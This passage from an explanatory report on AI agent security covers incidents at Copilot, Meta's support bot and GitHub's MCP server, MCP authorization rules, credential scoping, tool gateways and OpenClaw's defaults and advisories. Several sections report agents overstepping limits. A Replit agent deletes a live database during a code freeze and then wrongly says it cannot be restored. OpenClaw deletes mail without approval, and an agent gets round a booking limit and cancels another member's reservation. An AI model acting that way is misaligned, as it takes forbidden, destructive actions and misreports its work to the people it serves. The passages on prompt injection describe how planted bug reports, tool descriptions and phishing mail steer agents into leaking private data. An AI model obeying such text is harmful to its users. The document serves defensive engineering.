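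Microsoft fixed SearchLeak, then patched another flaw in August. According to the OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), the second flaw was also exploited through a crafted link and affected both the personal and business versions of Copilot. Restricting external email probably wouldn't have stopped either attack if the victim received the link some other way, since the attacker's instructions didn't need to come from a message Copilot retrieved.

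### Meta's support bot and the rights of a company

Copilot acts with one employee's access rights, which limit the damage if someone hijacks it. A customer-support agent may instead use the company's authority to make changes for anyone who contacts it, so the company needs to verify that the person asking for a change is entitled to it.

Meta used an AI tool called High Touch Support to help people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts, who could ask it to email them a password reset link. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the tool failed to check that the email address they gave matched the one on the account. An attacker could therefore receive a reset link for someone else's account and take over that account, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

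The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people as affected. SecurityWeek explains that the true number may be lower, because Meta's count could include some account owners who had reset their own passwords. An intruder might have seen information including direct messages, contact details and dates of birth.

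Attackers briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force, according to Krebs on Security (2026). They also claimed to have taken short account names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars.

Krebs on Security described the attackers as tricking the bot, and the threat researcher Ian Goldin compared the attack to deceiving a human support worker. Meta said the tool "functioned as intended" and the error was in separate code. The two accounts are compatible, since the attackers asked the bot for something they had no right to receive and the account system allowed it.

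Training the model to resist prompt injection wouldn't have solved this, because the attacker was the bot's user and there was no hidden instruction in an email or web page for the model to ignore. The model also couldn't verify who owned an account from a conversation, however convincing.

The account-recovery service should have used ordinary code to compare the requested address with the one already on the account before sending a link, and refused if they differed. Legitimate owners who have lost access to their old email need another way to prove their identity, such as a code sent to a phone number already on file. The bot can explain that process, but it shouldn't be able to waive it.

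Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required affected users to authenticate again. It promised to fix the address check before relaunching the tool, and began reviewing similar recovery systems across its platforms. Meta could also limit the damage from a future mistake by giving the bot a temporary credential that works for only one account and is issued only after separate code verifies the owner.

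## The Model Context Protocol and the credentials agents carry

Copilot and Meta's support bot each work inside systems that one company controls. Many agents also connect to outside services, and each connection usually needs a credential, such as a password, a key or a token. If an attacker steers the agent, the credential's permissions determine how much damage she can do.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has become the usual standard for these connections. It sets firm rules about which server may accept a token, but only recommends limits on what the token permits.

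### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic published MCP in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zhou and Zhang who surveyed access control) describes MCP's three parts. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. The client is a component inside the host that manages connections. The server is a separate program that offers tools to the agent and carries out its calls.

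In the inbox example, the assistant is the host and a mail connector is the MCP server. The connector sends the host a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and an input format. The harness adds this list to the prompt so that the model can choose a tool. When the model calls one, the client passes the call to the connector, which uses a credential to open the mailbox.

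A local MCP server runs on the user's computer, normally with the same file access she has. A remote one is a web service, so it needs a way to identify who is calling.

Using an MCP server often involves two credentials. The client uses one to reach the server, and the server uses another to reach the mailbox, database or other service behind it. MCP's authorization rules mainly cover the first.

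### What the standard requires

The rules build on OAuth, a widely used standard that gives an application limited access to an account without revealing the user's password. A connection to a remote server works roughly like this:

1. The client contacts the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and tells it which authorization server issues tokens.
2. The client opens a web page where the user logs in and approves the access.
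3. The authorization server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret value it created at the start, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
4. The client sends the token with every request, and the MCP server checks that it is valid for that server.

These checks are hard enforcement.

The first version of MCP did not require authentication. The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1, and in June the standard began requiring clients to name the server each token is for. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) change list, this prevents a malicious server from obtaining tokens.

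The version in force at the end of 2025 dates from 25 November. These are some of the rules in its Model Context Protocol authorization text:

| Rule | Strength |
|---|---|
| Protect a server with authorization | Optional |
| If there is authorization, implement OAuth 2.1 on the authorization server | Must |
| Name the MCP server when requesting a token | Must |
| Reject tokens meant for other servers, and never pass them on | Must |
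| Request only the permissions the task needs | Should |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Should |

A connector could meet every "must" requirement in this table and still accept a token that lets the agent read, send and delete all of the user's mail for months.

The advice to request few permissions is weaker when the server doesn't specify which permissions a request needs, because the client then asks for every permission on the server's published list. The standard intends that list to be minimal, but the server's developer decides what goes on it.

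The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated 28 July 2026, still makes authorization optional (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026). If a login response identifies its sender, clients must now check that it came from the authorization server they expected. According to the release post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), this fixes a vulnerability in which a client could confuse two authorization servers. The new version also deprecates dynamic client registration, which lets unknown clients register automatically.

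These changes make a token harder to steal or misdirect, but they don't reduce the permissions it grants. If the agent needs a new permission partway through its work, the client should request it along with all the permissions requested before. This keeps the agent from losing access mid-task, but its token tends to accumulate permissions.

Organisations can now manage these connections centrally. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, announced an extension that gives employees access to approved MCP servers when they first log in, without a separate consent screen for each. An administrator probably examines a connection more carefully than an employee who wants to dismiss a prompt, though an administrator's mistake affects everyone.

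### Honest descriptions and informed consent

The standard also has rules that software can't check. Its principles require users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations", according to Model Context Protocol. A host can record that users consented, but it can't verify that they understood what they agreed to. *Tool Metadata Poisoning* quotes the specification's statement that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

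Tool descriptions have the same problem. The server's developer writes the description, and *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) points out that the model reads it as trusted context. Suppose the user adds a weather tool from an unknown developer alongside her mail connector. If the weather tool's description contains instructions about email, the model may follow them the next time it handles her mail, even if it never calls the weather tool.

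An approval prompt for the weather tool wouldn't prevent this, because the tool's description reaches the model before anyone approves a tool call (Trail of Bits, *Jumping the line*, 2025). The mail connector's OAuth checks wouldn't either, because the request would come from the right client with a valid token.

The standard requires clients to treat a tool's annotations, such as a label that marks it "read-only", as untrusted unless they trust the server. A harness can comply by ignoring that label when it decides whether to ask for approval. But it can't withhold the tool's description from the model, which needs it to use the tool.

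A developer can also change a description after the user has approved it. Willison found that some clients showed users the original description but didn't notify them when it changed, and he recommended that clients do so. Zhou and Zhang describe a research design called ETDI, in which the provider signs each version of a tool's definition along with the permissions it needs. The signature lets a host detect tampering and identify the provider, but a dishonest provider can still sign a misleading description.

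Running a local MCP server in a sandbox limits what its code can do, but its tool descriptions still enter the prompt, where they can influence how the model uses other tools. FIDES doesn't solve this problem, because its guarantee assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

### What surveys of real servers found

Since authorization is optional, the standard alone doesn't show how well real servers are protected. Four surveys give some idea, but they counted different things.

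In *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, Skverer (2025) examined 5,205 open-source projects for the security company Astrix, using a language model to identify the credentials each server used from the project's introductory file. The servers used these credentials mostly to reach the services behind them. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers.

Zhou and colleagues instead contacted live remote servers and checked what a client needed to use them. Padilla tested servers exposed to the internet in July 2026. The newest count comes from an engineer's blog post, *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026), so it deserves less weight than the two research papers.

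| Survey | Sample | No authentication | Long-lived keys or static tokens | OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | 5,205 projects, including some that weren't servers | Not measured | 53% | 8.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% | 29.00% | 30.45% |
| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 8.2% |
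| Aleinikov, December 2026 | 8,774 remote servers | 53% | Not reported separately | Not reported separately |

The samples behind the 40.55% and 53% figures came from different sources, so the rise isn't evidence that security got worse. Padilla's low OAuth figure may partly reflect the method. An outsider without a login can test an open server more easily than a protected one, so open servers may be overrepresented.

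Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home addresses.

Using OAuth didn't guarantee a secure setup. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Many could lead to leaked data or a stolen account. Flaws in dynamic client registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers, which supports MCP's decision to deprecate the feature. But the researchers selected only servers that offered it, so the rate doesn't apply to all 2,428 OAuth servers they had found.

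Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up with the changes.

Long-lived keys are harder to eliminate. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that some services behind MCP servers don't support OAuth, so users have to supply a key. In Skverer's survey, 79% of the servers that used such keys read them from environment variables. The MCP standard recommends that local servers get their credentials from the environment. The greater danger is that a stolen key may work for months, often with more permissions than the current task needs.

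### The GitHub case

A broad token can cause a leak even if nobody steals it. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs showed this with GitHub's official MCP server.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a developer who has public and private projects on GitHub and has connected Claude Desktop to her account. Anyone can file a bug report on the public project, and a stranger files one containing instructions for an agent. The developer then asks Claude to look at the open reports.

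Claude reads the stranger's report and follows the instructions in it. Claude opens the private projects, gathers information about the developer and includes it in a proposed change to the public project, where anybody can read it. In the demonstration, the leaked details included the names of private projects, a plan to move to South America and a salary.

Claude Desktop asked for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users chose "Always allow" and stopped monitoring individual actions. The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a server patch alone.

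This made the agent a confused deputy, because the stranger couldn't read the private projects but could influence an agent that had permission to.

| Request to GitHub | Who wanted it | Whose rights GitHub checked |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public bug reports | The developer | The developer's |
| Read the private projects | The stranger | The developer's |
| Post in the public project | The stranger | The developer's |

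GitHub enforced its access rules correctly. The developer was allowed to take all three actions, and GitHub could not tell from the token that a stranger's text had prompted two of them.

MCP's security guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which a malicious client gains access through a proxy server without proper consent. The requirement to tie each token to one MCP server wouldn't have stopped the GitHub leak either, because the agent used the right server throughout.

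### What a narrower token would have changed

The agent needed only to read bug reports in one public project. GitHub offers tokens limited to a single project, as a commenter pointed out in the discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*. Different tokens would have led to different outcomes:

| Token | Private projects | Public project |
|---|---|---|
| All projects, read and write | The agent can read them and publish what it finds | The agent can change it |
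| All projects, read only | The agent can read them but can't publish through GitHub | The agent can't change it |
| Public project only, read and write | The agent can't read them | The agent can change it |
| Public project only, read only | The agent can't read them | The agent can't change it |

Any of the last three tokens would have stopped this leak, even if the model had followed every instruction in the stranger's report. The second leaves more risk than the others because private data can still enter the prompt, and another connected tool might send it out. With the third, a stranger could still get the agent to post nonsense in the public project.

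With the last token, the agent can't read the developer's private projects, no matter who steers the model. This guarantee assumes that GitHub enforces the token's limits and that the agent can't find a broader credential elsewhere, such as a saved login on the same computer.

Narrowing the developer's token is inconvenient because she would need another one if she later wanted the agent to compare a public bug report with private code. Invariant Labs argues that token permissions are often too rigid for agents and proposes a rule, enforced by its own product, that limits the agent to one project per session. Code checks the project named in each call and blocks the call if it differs from the project in earlier calls. The developer can keep her broad token, but the agent still can't complete a legitimate task that needs two projects.

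GitHub added a different protection in August 2025. Its remote MCP server now scans tool calls involving public projects for secrets such as access tokens. This could stop an agent from publishing one, but it probably wouldn't have caught the salary or the moving plans, which don't look like credentials.

### A credential for each task

Developers shouldn't have to create a new token by hand for every request. OpenAI's August 2026 enterprise guide describes how a company's systems could issue narrow credentials automatically.

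Each agent has its own identity, separate from that of the employee it works for. When the employee gives it a task, the system creates a task token that links the employee, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The agent's software exchanges this token for a short-lived credential that covers a specific service and action. The service then allows or refuses each request based on who is acting, for whom and within what limits.

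In the GitHub case, the request to look at bug reports could have produced a credential that let the agent read reports in the public project and nothing else, and that expired after a few minutes. The developer's own access would have stayed the same.

A separate identity for the agent also helps after something goes wrong, because administrators can tell the agent's actions from the employee's in the logs and can cut off the agent without locking the employee out. OpenAI cautions that stopping an agent may leave its tokens valid and that revoking a credential may not stop work already under way, so security teams need to be able to do both.

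Limits on access aren't always enough. The guide's invoice agent tried to renew a document-signing subscription, and the supplier and the amount could both be within the rules. According to OpenAI, an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent might infer that the renewal helps with its task and try to pay.

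A simple payment rule would allow it:

```
allow payment if
    supplier is approved
    and amount <= 500
```

A company could add a condition that ties the payment to the agent's actual job:

```
    and the payment matches an approved, unpaid invoice
```

The renewal has no approved invoice, so the payment service would refuse it or refer it to a person. This works only if the service looks up the invoice in the company's records and compares the supplier and amount with those in the payment request. If it accepted any invoice number the agent supplied, the agent could attach a number from an unrelated bill.

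This works well for invoices because the company already records which ones it has approved. There is no similar record for "sort out my inbox", so someone or something has to work out what that request permits.

### The IETF draft and NIST's work

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has a draft that covers much of the same ground as OpenAI's guide. The draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), combines existing standards instead of inventing a new protocol. Its contributors include people from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and the identity company Okta.

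In the draft, every agent has a unique identifier, and a token for delegated work identifies both the agent and the user. The model must never have access to credentials, so an injected instruction can't make it reveal them. The draft calls static API keys an "antipattern" because they don't identify the agent, usually last a long time, and work for anyone who obtains them.

Kasselman and colleagues also propose stricter rules for approval prompts. When a user clicks "Allow" today, usually only the harness records the answer. The service receives the same token whether she approved the action or the prompt never appeared. The draft requires the authorization server to issue a grant for the action, for example after the user confirms it in an authenticator app. A click inside the agent's application isn't enough. A hijacked harness then couldn't simply fake her approval, although she could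 still approve something without reading it.

The draft recommends transaction tokens for requests that pass through several internal services. Each token is valid for one transaction with fixed details, such as the amount of a payment. Someone who finds a token in a log can't use it for a larger payment or a different one.

The draft leaves the translation of a task into permissions to a planning step before the agent requests access. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that choose permissions by comparing the meaning of each permission with the task. If a model makes that choice, the result depends on soft trust, though cryptography can still prevent an agent from passing on more authority than it received.

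Between July and September, an IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version. That version isn't yet a finished standard, and companies don't have to follow it. MCP's maintainers are also working on the problem. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) lists agent identity among the priorities for future versions.

NIST, the US standards agency, is at an earlier stage. OpenAI's guide cites an AI Agent Standards Initiative from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), along with CAISI's summary of public responses about agent security. Such a summary can help identify what a standard should cover, but it doesn't give buyers requirements to test a product against. The guide also draws on NIST's older "zero trust" architecture, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the company's network.

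### Gateways that check every tool call

Without waiting for these standards, companies can restrict their agents by routing tool calls through a gateway, a service between the agent and its tools that checks each call against written rules.

Amazon previewed a policy feature of this kind in December 2025 for Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. Developers write rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, and the gateway checks each call against them before passing it on. A rule can depend on the user's identity, the tool and the values in the call. For example, it might let customer-service staff issue refunds of up to $200 through an agent. This resembles Progent's approach, except that the checks run in a shared gateway instead of in each agent.

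The rules are hard enforcement, so persuading the model doesn't change them. What they can prevent depends on the information available to the gateway:

| Information | Can the gateway use it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | Yes | Block the payment tool |
| Values in the call | Yes, if it reads the full request | Refuse payments above $500 |
| User and agent | Yes, if the token identifies them | Allow payments only for the finance team |
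| Earlier calls | Only if it keeps a history | Allow one project per session |
| Source of a value | Only if something tracks it | Refuse an address taken from a stranger's email |
| The tool's later actions | Not from the call alone | None without a check at the tool or service |

In MCP's July 2026 version, clients now put the tool's name in a header, a short label attached to the request, so a gateway can authorize calls without reading the whole message. The gateway can use the header to block an email tool, but to allow email only to colleagues, it still has to read the recipient's address in the body of the request.

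As with Progent, such a rule can't distinguish between a colleague the user chose and one named in a hostile email. According to Zhou and Zhang, a research system called ToolFence also checks where sensitive values came from. It could therefore refuse a recipient that came from an email.

A gateway can also wrongly allow or block a call because it lacks information about what the tool will do. Suppose a tool called `update_calendar` also emails every guest. A rule that blocks the email tool but allows calendar changes would let those emails through. The company needs to find out what the tool does before approving it, or have the mail service check outgoing messages.

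Tools can change after that review. OpenAI notes that an update may let a read-only connector write data, and recommends blocking new actions until someone has reviewed them. A rule that permits only named tools blocks new tools, but it won't catch an existing tool that keeps its name and starts doing something else.

The gateway also has to be the only route to the service. If an agent has a shell, an open network connection and a key for the payment service, it can send the payment request directly and the gateway's rules won't apply. The company can prevent this by keeping the key in the gateway, blocking direct connections from the agent's sandbox, or having the payment service reject requests that don't come from the gateway.

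## OpenClaw: an agent with its owner's full authority

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it, under another name, in November 2025, and it spread rapidly early in 2026. Its central program, called a gateway, connects a model to whatever accounts, files and devices the owner has added. Unlike the gateways that companies put in front of their tools, it isn't a checkpoint. In the standard setup, it lets the agent run commands on the owner's machine without asking.

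An agent set up this way has most of its owner's authority, so a hostile message, a malicious add-on or an ordinary mistake can do about as much damage as the owner could.

### Gateway, channels, nodes and skills

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's design as of February. The gateway runs on the owner's computer and connects to channels such as iMessage, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord. When a message arrives, the gateway gathers the chat history, the available skills and the permitted tools, then calls a model. The default agent is Pi, the coding agent whose developers decided against a built-in sandbox.

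Other devices can join as nodes. According to Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability*, a node might be a phone or a second computer, and the gateway can use it to run commands, open the camera or read contacts.

A skill combines a tool with written instructions for using it. *VeriGrey* (2026) explains that the agent reads the descriptions of its skills, picks one and runs its scripts. Owners can get more skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where anyone can upload one. When *VeriGrey* appeared in March, the second most downloaded skill there let the agent find and add further skills by itself.

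OpenClaw's August 2026 announcement of version 2.0 describes a typical errand. The owner's brother sends an iMessage asking which iPad the owner bought for their father. At the owner's request, the agent searches the owner's email for the receipt and sends the brother the answer. This errand combines the three parts of the lethal trifecta, which are private data, a message from somebody else and a way to send data out. The brother's request is harmless, but the same access would let the agent send a contract to a stranger.

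The researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that more access makes these systems "more fun and interesting" but also more dangerous. He doubted that most users would fully understand the security problems.

### What the developers promise and disclaim

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets one trust boundary per gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority over tools, so a gateway should serve one person or a team whose members trust each other. People who don't trust each other need separate gateways, preferably on separate computers or user accounts. OpenClaw earlier described this as a single-user boundary.

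Organisations that ignore this advice can expose their members' data to one another. United Nations University's *From Laptop to Organization* warns that OpenClaw's default session mode puts all conversations in one shared context, where users can see each other's history, files and keys.

OpenClaw's developers rightly recommend that owners first decide who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and only then consider the model. They advise owners to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model. But the default settings do little to limit where the agent can act, because they let it run commands on the host computer without approval. The developers call this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself".

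They also close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a policy, a login check or the sandbox. Suppose the stranger's email causes an OpenClaw agent to forward the contract. If the owner has allowed the agent to read and send mail, the attack hasn't bypassed any of these controls, so the project doesn't count it as a vulnerability.

This is consistent and more candid than a vague promise of protection, but it leaves the owner with no guarantee against the stranger. The security company Varonis gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox containing fake credentials and customer records, then sent it four kinds of phishing message. The agent leaked fake cloud keys and customer data, according to a summary of the test in the security newsletter tl;dr sec.

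### What the software enforces

Most of OpenClaw's hard controls govern who can connect to the gateway, and the ones that limit the agent itself are off by default.

| Control | What code enforces | Default in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway address | Which computers can reach the gateway | Only the owner's own, except in container images |
| Pairing for people | An unknown sender gets a code, and the agent doesn't process the message | On for most chat channels |
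| Pairing for devices | A node can't run commands until the owner approves it | On |
| Connection scopes | What each connection may read, change or approve | On |
| Execution approvals | Which commands run, and which need an answer first | No restrictions and no prompts on the host |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs a command can reach | Off |

The first two defaults come from OpenClaw's *Security*. Pairing keeps a stranger from sending the agent orders over WhatsApp. It doesn't cover what the agent reads while working, so the stranger's text can still arrive in an email that the agent opens for its owner. By default, an agent with the messaging tool can also send messages to other conversations and on other messaging services.

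According to OpenClaw Playbook, a third-party guide, a connection is either an operator, which controls the gateway, or a node, which offers a device's capabilities. An operator's scopes can cover reading, writing, pairing and approvals, and the administrator scope includes all the others. These scopes limit what a colleague's connection can do, but the developers don't offer them as a way to protect hostile users from each other.

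Approving a device can grant more than the owner expects. When an administrator creates a setup link for a node, OpenClaw approves both the device and the first set of commands the device declares, which may include running any program. Adding commands later requires a new approval.

Execution approvals are the control most relevant to a hijacked agent. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists five modes:

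- **Deny** blocks every command on the host.
- **Allowlist** runs listed commands and refuses the rest.
- **Ask** runs listed commands and asks about the rest.
- **Auto** sends eligible unlisted commands to a reviewer that can allow them once, refuse them or ask the user.
- **Full** runs everything without ordinary prompts.

In the stricter modes, an approval applies to an exact command in an exact folder, and OpenClaw refuses to run a script that has changed since the owner approved it. If a command needs approval and nobody can answer the prompt, OpenClaw refuses it by default. But the developers admit they can't track every file a program might load, and an approved command can still change anything its user account can change.

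None of this helps an owner who keeps the default mode, "full". The default may once have been stricter. OSV's *OpenClaw*, an older advisory about command lists on Macs, indicates that a standard installation refused host commands. By April 2026, OpenClaw described its no-approval mode, nicknamed "YOLO", as "now the default host behavior".

The sandbox is also optional, and The Register noted in its review of version 2.0 that it was still off by default. The earlier classification of OpenClaw as a harness without built-in isolation therefore fits default installations, but not all of them. Even with the sandbox on, the gateway and any tools the owner exempts run outside it.

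In an October experiment described in ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026), a tester ran version 2026.9.3 on a Mac mini with a small Qwen model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its configured workspace. It refused one request to create a file there, but that refusal was an example of soft trust. OpenClaw's audit command flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem.

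### Exposed installations and malicious skills

CertiK's *OpenClaw Security Report* counts more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, in 82 countries. Attackers couldn't necessarily control all of them, since a reachable gateway may still require a password or token. But CertiK considers careless setup at least as risky as bugs in the code. An attacker can misuse an agent that has broad tools and no sandbox even when the agent works as designed. MITRE (2026), a non-profit research organisation, likewise suggested that the most dangerous attacks may abuse trust, configuration and autonomy rather than low-level bugs alone.

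Keeping the gateway off the internet wasn't always enough either. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.1.29 that an attacker could exploit by getting the owner to click a malicious link. Oasis Security found another flaw that let a website take over an agent running on the visitor's computer. In that case, the gateway trusted connections from the same machine, including those from the owner's web browser.

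Malicious skills could do harm without exploiting a software flaw. In early February 2026, the security company Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and identified 341 as malicious, nearly all from a single campaign. The same month, another security company, Snyk, scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second marketplace, confirmed 76 malicious payloads, and found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills. The two counts don't show a trend because the samples and methods differ.

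*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites a Trend Micro report on skills that installed Atomic, a program that steals passwords and other data from Macs. In June, after the first wave of publicity, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

A marketplace scanner can reject only the malware it recognises. A sandbox would limit what a skill's scripts can access even if the scanner misses malware, but the skill's written instructions would still reach the model, as MCP tool descriptions do.

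### Counting the advisories

By mid-February, OpenClaw had 73 disclosed vulnerabilities. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that the company AISLE found 15 of them in a couple of weeks using an autonomous AI system.

Reports then came in much faster than maintainers could comfortably handle. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw counts 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports marked critical, they published 14 and closed 95.

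The total of 1,309 therefore exaggerates the number of flaws, since some reports described only the agent running commands, as it is designed to do. Still, 535 published advisories in 110 days is nearly five a day. The maintainers also judge reports by their own trust model, which excludes most prompt injection, so the 746 closed reports don't show how many ways an outsider could misuse a typical installation.

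Two of the confirmed flaws undermined controls that owners might have relied on. *Here's why it's prudent for OpenClaw users to assume compromise* (2026) describes how anyone with the lowest level of connection permission could gain administrator access and then reach everything the agent could. The software checked whether the connection was allowed to approve devices, but not whether it was allowed to grant the access it was approving.

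In the other case, a guard was supposed to stop the model from changing its owner's security settings. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* explains that the guard relied on a list of protected settings that developers maintained by hand. The list did not include some sensitive settings added to the software later, so a hijacked model could make lasting changes to them. Roy's list of forbidden commands had the same weakness. A list of the few settings the model may change would fail more safely, because the guard would block changes to any setting missing from it.

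In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) studied security concerns reported by users and developers. They searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 GitHub issues with security labels, and kept 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern. These contained 521 instances of 59 types of weakness, mostly in access control, exposure of sensitive data, injection and unsafe execution. Akhond and colleagues didn't test whether each one was exploitable. They conclude that the problems come from recurring failures at trust boundaries, not just from isolated bugs.

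### What changed, and what is enforced now

The project fixed authentication errors, sandbox bypasses and mistakes in its approval system. It also moved functions out of the core into plugins, so an ordinary installation contains less code to attack. To keep secrets out of prompts and logs, it began storing references to credentials instead of the credentials themselves. Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has kept a node's commands disabled until the owner approves its pairing.

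Owners can now run Codex inside OpenClaw and use Codex's controls, including the Guardian reviewer. ClawHub has more active moderation, although its automated warnings are often wrong. In one month of spring 2026, the team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals over skills that the scanner had wrongly flagged.

Trail of Bits later audited the code as part of an OpenAI programme. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, of which two were high severity and none critical. By version 2026.8.1, the project had fixed all those that needed action. Some of the vulnerabilities arose because the software checked permission only at the start of a task, so an agent could keep using access that its owner had withdrawn.

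These changes strengthen the boundary around the gateway. As of November 2026, however, a new owner who accepts the defaults still gets an agent that can run any command her user account permits. She can make the agent ask before running unlisted commands by choosing one preset, called "cautious", and she can turn on the sandbox separately.

Steinberger has objected to research that tests OpenClaw under unsafe settings. *Agents of Chaos* reports serious failures in six OpenClaw agents that twenty researchers attacked for two weeks. He complains that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled the guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if this were the default setup. His complaint is fair about the administrator rights and guardrails. But by late 2026 the project's own documentation said that OpenClaw ran shell commands on the host without asking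 for approval by default, and the sandbox was off unless the owner enabled it.

### Mistakes that reach as far as the permissions

Most of these controls are meant to stop other people from using the agent. An owner also needs protection from the agent's own mistakes, which a working login check doesn't provide. Akhond and colleagues reconstruct a case in which every step is plausible and no attacker is involved. The user asks OpenClaw to debug a project, and the agent looks through the configuration files, finds passwords and keys, and may repeat them in its answer.

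An agent's mistakes can also affect people other than its owner. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Aikido asked OpenClaw, running Claude Opus 4.6, to make a gym booking. The agent got around a seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs, and in two it cancelled another member's reservation. The booking service could have prevented both by checking the date and owner of each reservation on its own server.

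#### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. On her much larger real one, the agent began deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it.

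Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction, when a harness shortens a long conversation to fit the model's context limit. A better model or summary might have kept the instruction. But the requirement to get her approval existed only as text in the prompt, and the agent had permission to delete mail the whole time.

A read-only mail credential would have prevented the agent from deleting anything. Yue could then have deleted the suggested messages herself. If she wanted the agent to delete them, a rule stored outside the conversation could have made the harness hold each batch until she confirmed. A stop command that the harness executes without passing it to the model would at least have reduced the losses.

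#### Replit's production database

The same kind of failure had occurred in July 2025 with Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using it to develop an application. He had told the agent to make no changes during a code freeze, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that he couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

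A code freeze that exists only in the agent's instructions can't prevent the agent from making changes. The agent should have had a credential for a separate development database and none for the live one. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate the two automatically. The agent could still wreck the development database, but a developer can replace that. Backups that the agent can't delete protect the live data when somebody has to let the agent change it.

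#### Kiro and the AWS outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The interruption affected a tool that customers in part of China use to track their cloud spending.

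Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Amazon added that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem.

Amazon is right about which limit was missing. A role without permission to delete the production environment would have contained the error, as would a deployment system that required a second person's approval. Amazon has since introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Its reply is less convincing as a defence of the agent, because excess permissions can go unused for years if the people who hold them know that deleting a live service is a drastic way to fix it. The same permissions are more dangerous when held by an agent that doesn't reliably exercise the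 same caution.

Such errors aren't confined to a few products: Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving.

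## Why most products rely on soft trust

A read-only credential, a separate database or a second person's approval would have contained the accidents in Summer Yue's inbox, at Replit and at AWS. Engineers have used all three for decades, yet most agent products still leave their most consequential decisions to a model's judgement or a user's attention. People give several reasons for this, some with much better evidence than others.

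### The cases side by side

Unless the table says otherwise, it describes default settings in late 2026.

| Case | Enforced outside the model | Against whom | Assumption | Left to a model or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Commands can't write outside permitted folders or use the network | Anyone who gets a command to run | The kernel and the sandbox work | Requests for wider access |
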